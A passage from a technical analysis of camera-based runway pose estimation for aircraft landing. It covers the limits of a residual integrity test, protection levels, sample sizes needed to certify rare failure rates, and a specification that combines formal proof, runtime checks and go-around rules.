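| One near corner 10 pixels too far out | 2.2 | Accepted | 730 m too close, 50 m too low, 10 m to one side |
| Far end placed 184 m too near | 0.1 | Accepted | 5.5 m too low, 0.1° in pitch |
| All corners 10 pixels to the right | 0 | Accepted | 0.3° in yaw |
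| Near corners 10 pixels, far corners 5 pixels to the right | 0 | Accepted | 15 m sideways |

The second row agrees with the protection levels of Beyer Bruvik and colleagues, whose along-track bound also exceeded 700 m at 2 km with a sharper camera. The weakness comes from having only two spare measurements.

### What the check cannot see

The third row uses an error that Valentin and colleagues observed and then simulated on all their validation images. They report that the test clearly separated these cases from normal ones. The test would miss the error on the example runway, because moving the far end by 184 m changes its width by less than half a pixel. Detection must therefore depend on distance, image sharpness and the predicted σ, so a designer would have to repeat the test for each range of distances.

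The follow-up theory doesn't guarantee detection here either, because misplacing the far end of the runway makes two corners wrong. With four corners and an unknown attitude, its guarantee covers only one wrong corner at a time, since two correct corners aren't enough to determine the pose.

The last two rows show a limitation that changing the threshold cannot fix. If the errors move all the corners to where another valid pose would put them, PnP finds that pose with zero residual. Valentin and colleagues acknowledge that the test gets weaker as corner errors become more correlated and cannot detect perfectly correlated errors. Mistaking a parallel runway of the same size for the intended one is an extreme case, because the network locates all four corners correctly but on the wrong runway.

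Other sensors help by excluding some of the false poses. If inertial sensors supply the exact attitude, a 10-pixel shift of all corners can no longer be mistaken for yaw, and T rises to 40, above the threshold of 31 for five spare measurements. The error in the last row still leaves no residual, because a camera 15 m to the side would see exactly those corners. A radio altimeter would detect the 50 m height error in the second row.

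Beyer Bruvik and colleagues account for undetected errors by comparing the protection level with the alert limit. If the protection level is larger, the system is declared unavailable, even if T is small. Computing the protection level requires the probability that a corner is badly wrong. Corner networks lack the historical records that satellite navigation has for this, so the study assumes a probability of 1 in 10,000 for each corner, independently of the others.

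If corners fail independently, two or more fail together in only about 6 of every 100 million images, and the calculation neglects these cases. But the 2025 study calls misplacing the far end of the runway a common failure mode, and this error moves two corners at once. The independence assumption therefore probably makes the protection levels too optimistic.

### How many failure-free samples a small probability needs

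Testing could supply the missing failure rates if they weren't so small. Suppose a failure has probability p and n independent samples contain none. To conclude with 99% confidence that p is below 10⁻⁷, the limit that the FAA calls extremely remote, n must be large enough that

(1 − 10⁻⁷)ⁿ ≤ 0.01,

which requires about 46 million samples. A single failure raises the number to 66 million. For a limit of 10⁻⁹, even a perfect record needs 4.6 billion.

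Collecting 46 million images at six per second would take three months, but successive images are far from independent. If each one-minute approach counts as one sample, collecting 46 million samples would take 88 years of continuous flying.

Conformal calibration doesn't reduce the number of images needed. The most cautious threshold it can choose from n images is the largest score among them. With that threshold, the probability that the system's failure rate exceeds 10⁻⁷ is (1 − 10⁻⁷)ⁿ, so 99% confidence that the rate is at most 10⁻⁷ again requires 46 million images.

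LARD 2.0 has around 110,000 images. If a network handled all of them correctly and the images were independent, we could say with 99% confidence that its failure rate is below about 1 in 24,000. If all the images from one airport succeed or fail together, there are effectively only 260 samples, one per airport, and the upper limit rises to 1.8%.

### Combining proof, check and action

Each kind of evidence covers a gap in the others:

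| Evidence | What it covers | What it relies on | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Proof | Every image in X | A formula for X that includes the real disturbance | Everything outside X |
| Coverage | The average over images like the calibration images | Exchangeability | A bad airport, new weather, an attack |
| Residual test | Each image in flight | Correct σ, few wrong corners | Errors that fit another pose |

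A specification can use a proof for disturbances with a known form, such as moderate changes in brightness, and a checked bound for the rest. Let p be the true pose, p̂(x) the estimate, and c(x) the result of the runtime check. The specification then has three conditions:

for all x in X, ‖p̂(x) − p‖ ≤ ε;

Pr(c(x) = pass and ‖p̂(x) − p‖ > ε) ≤ β;

for all x in X′, c(x) = pass.

The second condition limits how often a wrong estimate passes the check, over all images in service. If one estimate in 1,000 is wrong and the check catches 99% of the wrong ones, the condition holds only if β is at least 10⁻⁵. The third condition keeps the system usable on the images X′ for which it must give an answer.

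The check could reject an image if T is too large, if the pose set is empty or extends beyond the tolerance, or if the estimate disagrees with the radio altimeter.

A verifier can also help with the third condition. If it proves that every corner coordinate stays within τ pixels of the truth, the linear form of T can't exceed 8·(τ/σ)², because PnP can only reduce the sum of squares. With a threshold of 23, the residual test is then guaranteed to pass if τ is at most 1.7σ. Because the network also outputs σ, the verifier must prove a lower bound on σ too.

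The specification also has to define what happens after a rejection. The system withholds its output, and the aircraft goes around unless another approved source can take over. Ending an approach after a single rejected image may be too strict. At 30 m/s on a 3° path, the camera takes about 117 images between a height of 100 ft and touchdown. If false alarms are independent and occur once in 100,000 images, about 1 approach in 850 would end in an unnecessary go-around below 100 ft, which exceeds the FAA's limit of 1 in 1,000 for failures of this kind. If the real errors are 20% larger than predicted, the rate rises to about 1 in 25.

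Waiting for two rejections in a row would delay the response by only a sixth of a second and would almost eliminate false alarms if they were independent. They probably come in runs, so the gain would be smaller. The specification should state how many rejected images trigger the action, how long the aircraft may fly on inertial data before that, and the height below which it must finish the landing with other sensors because a go-around is no longer safe.
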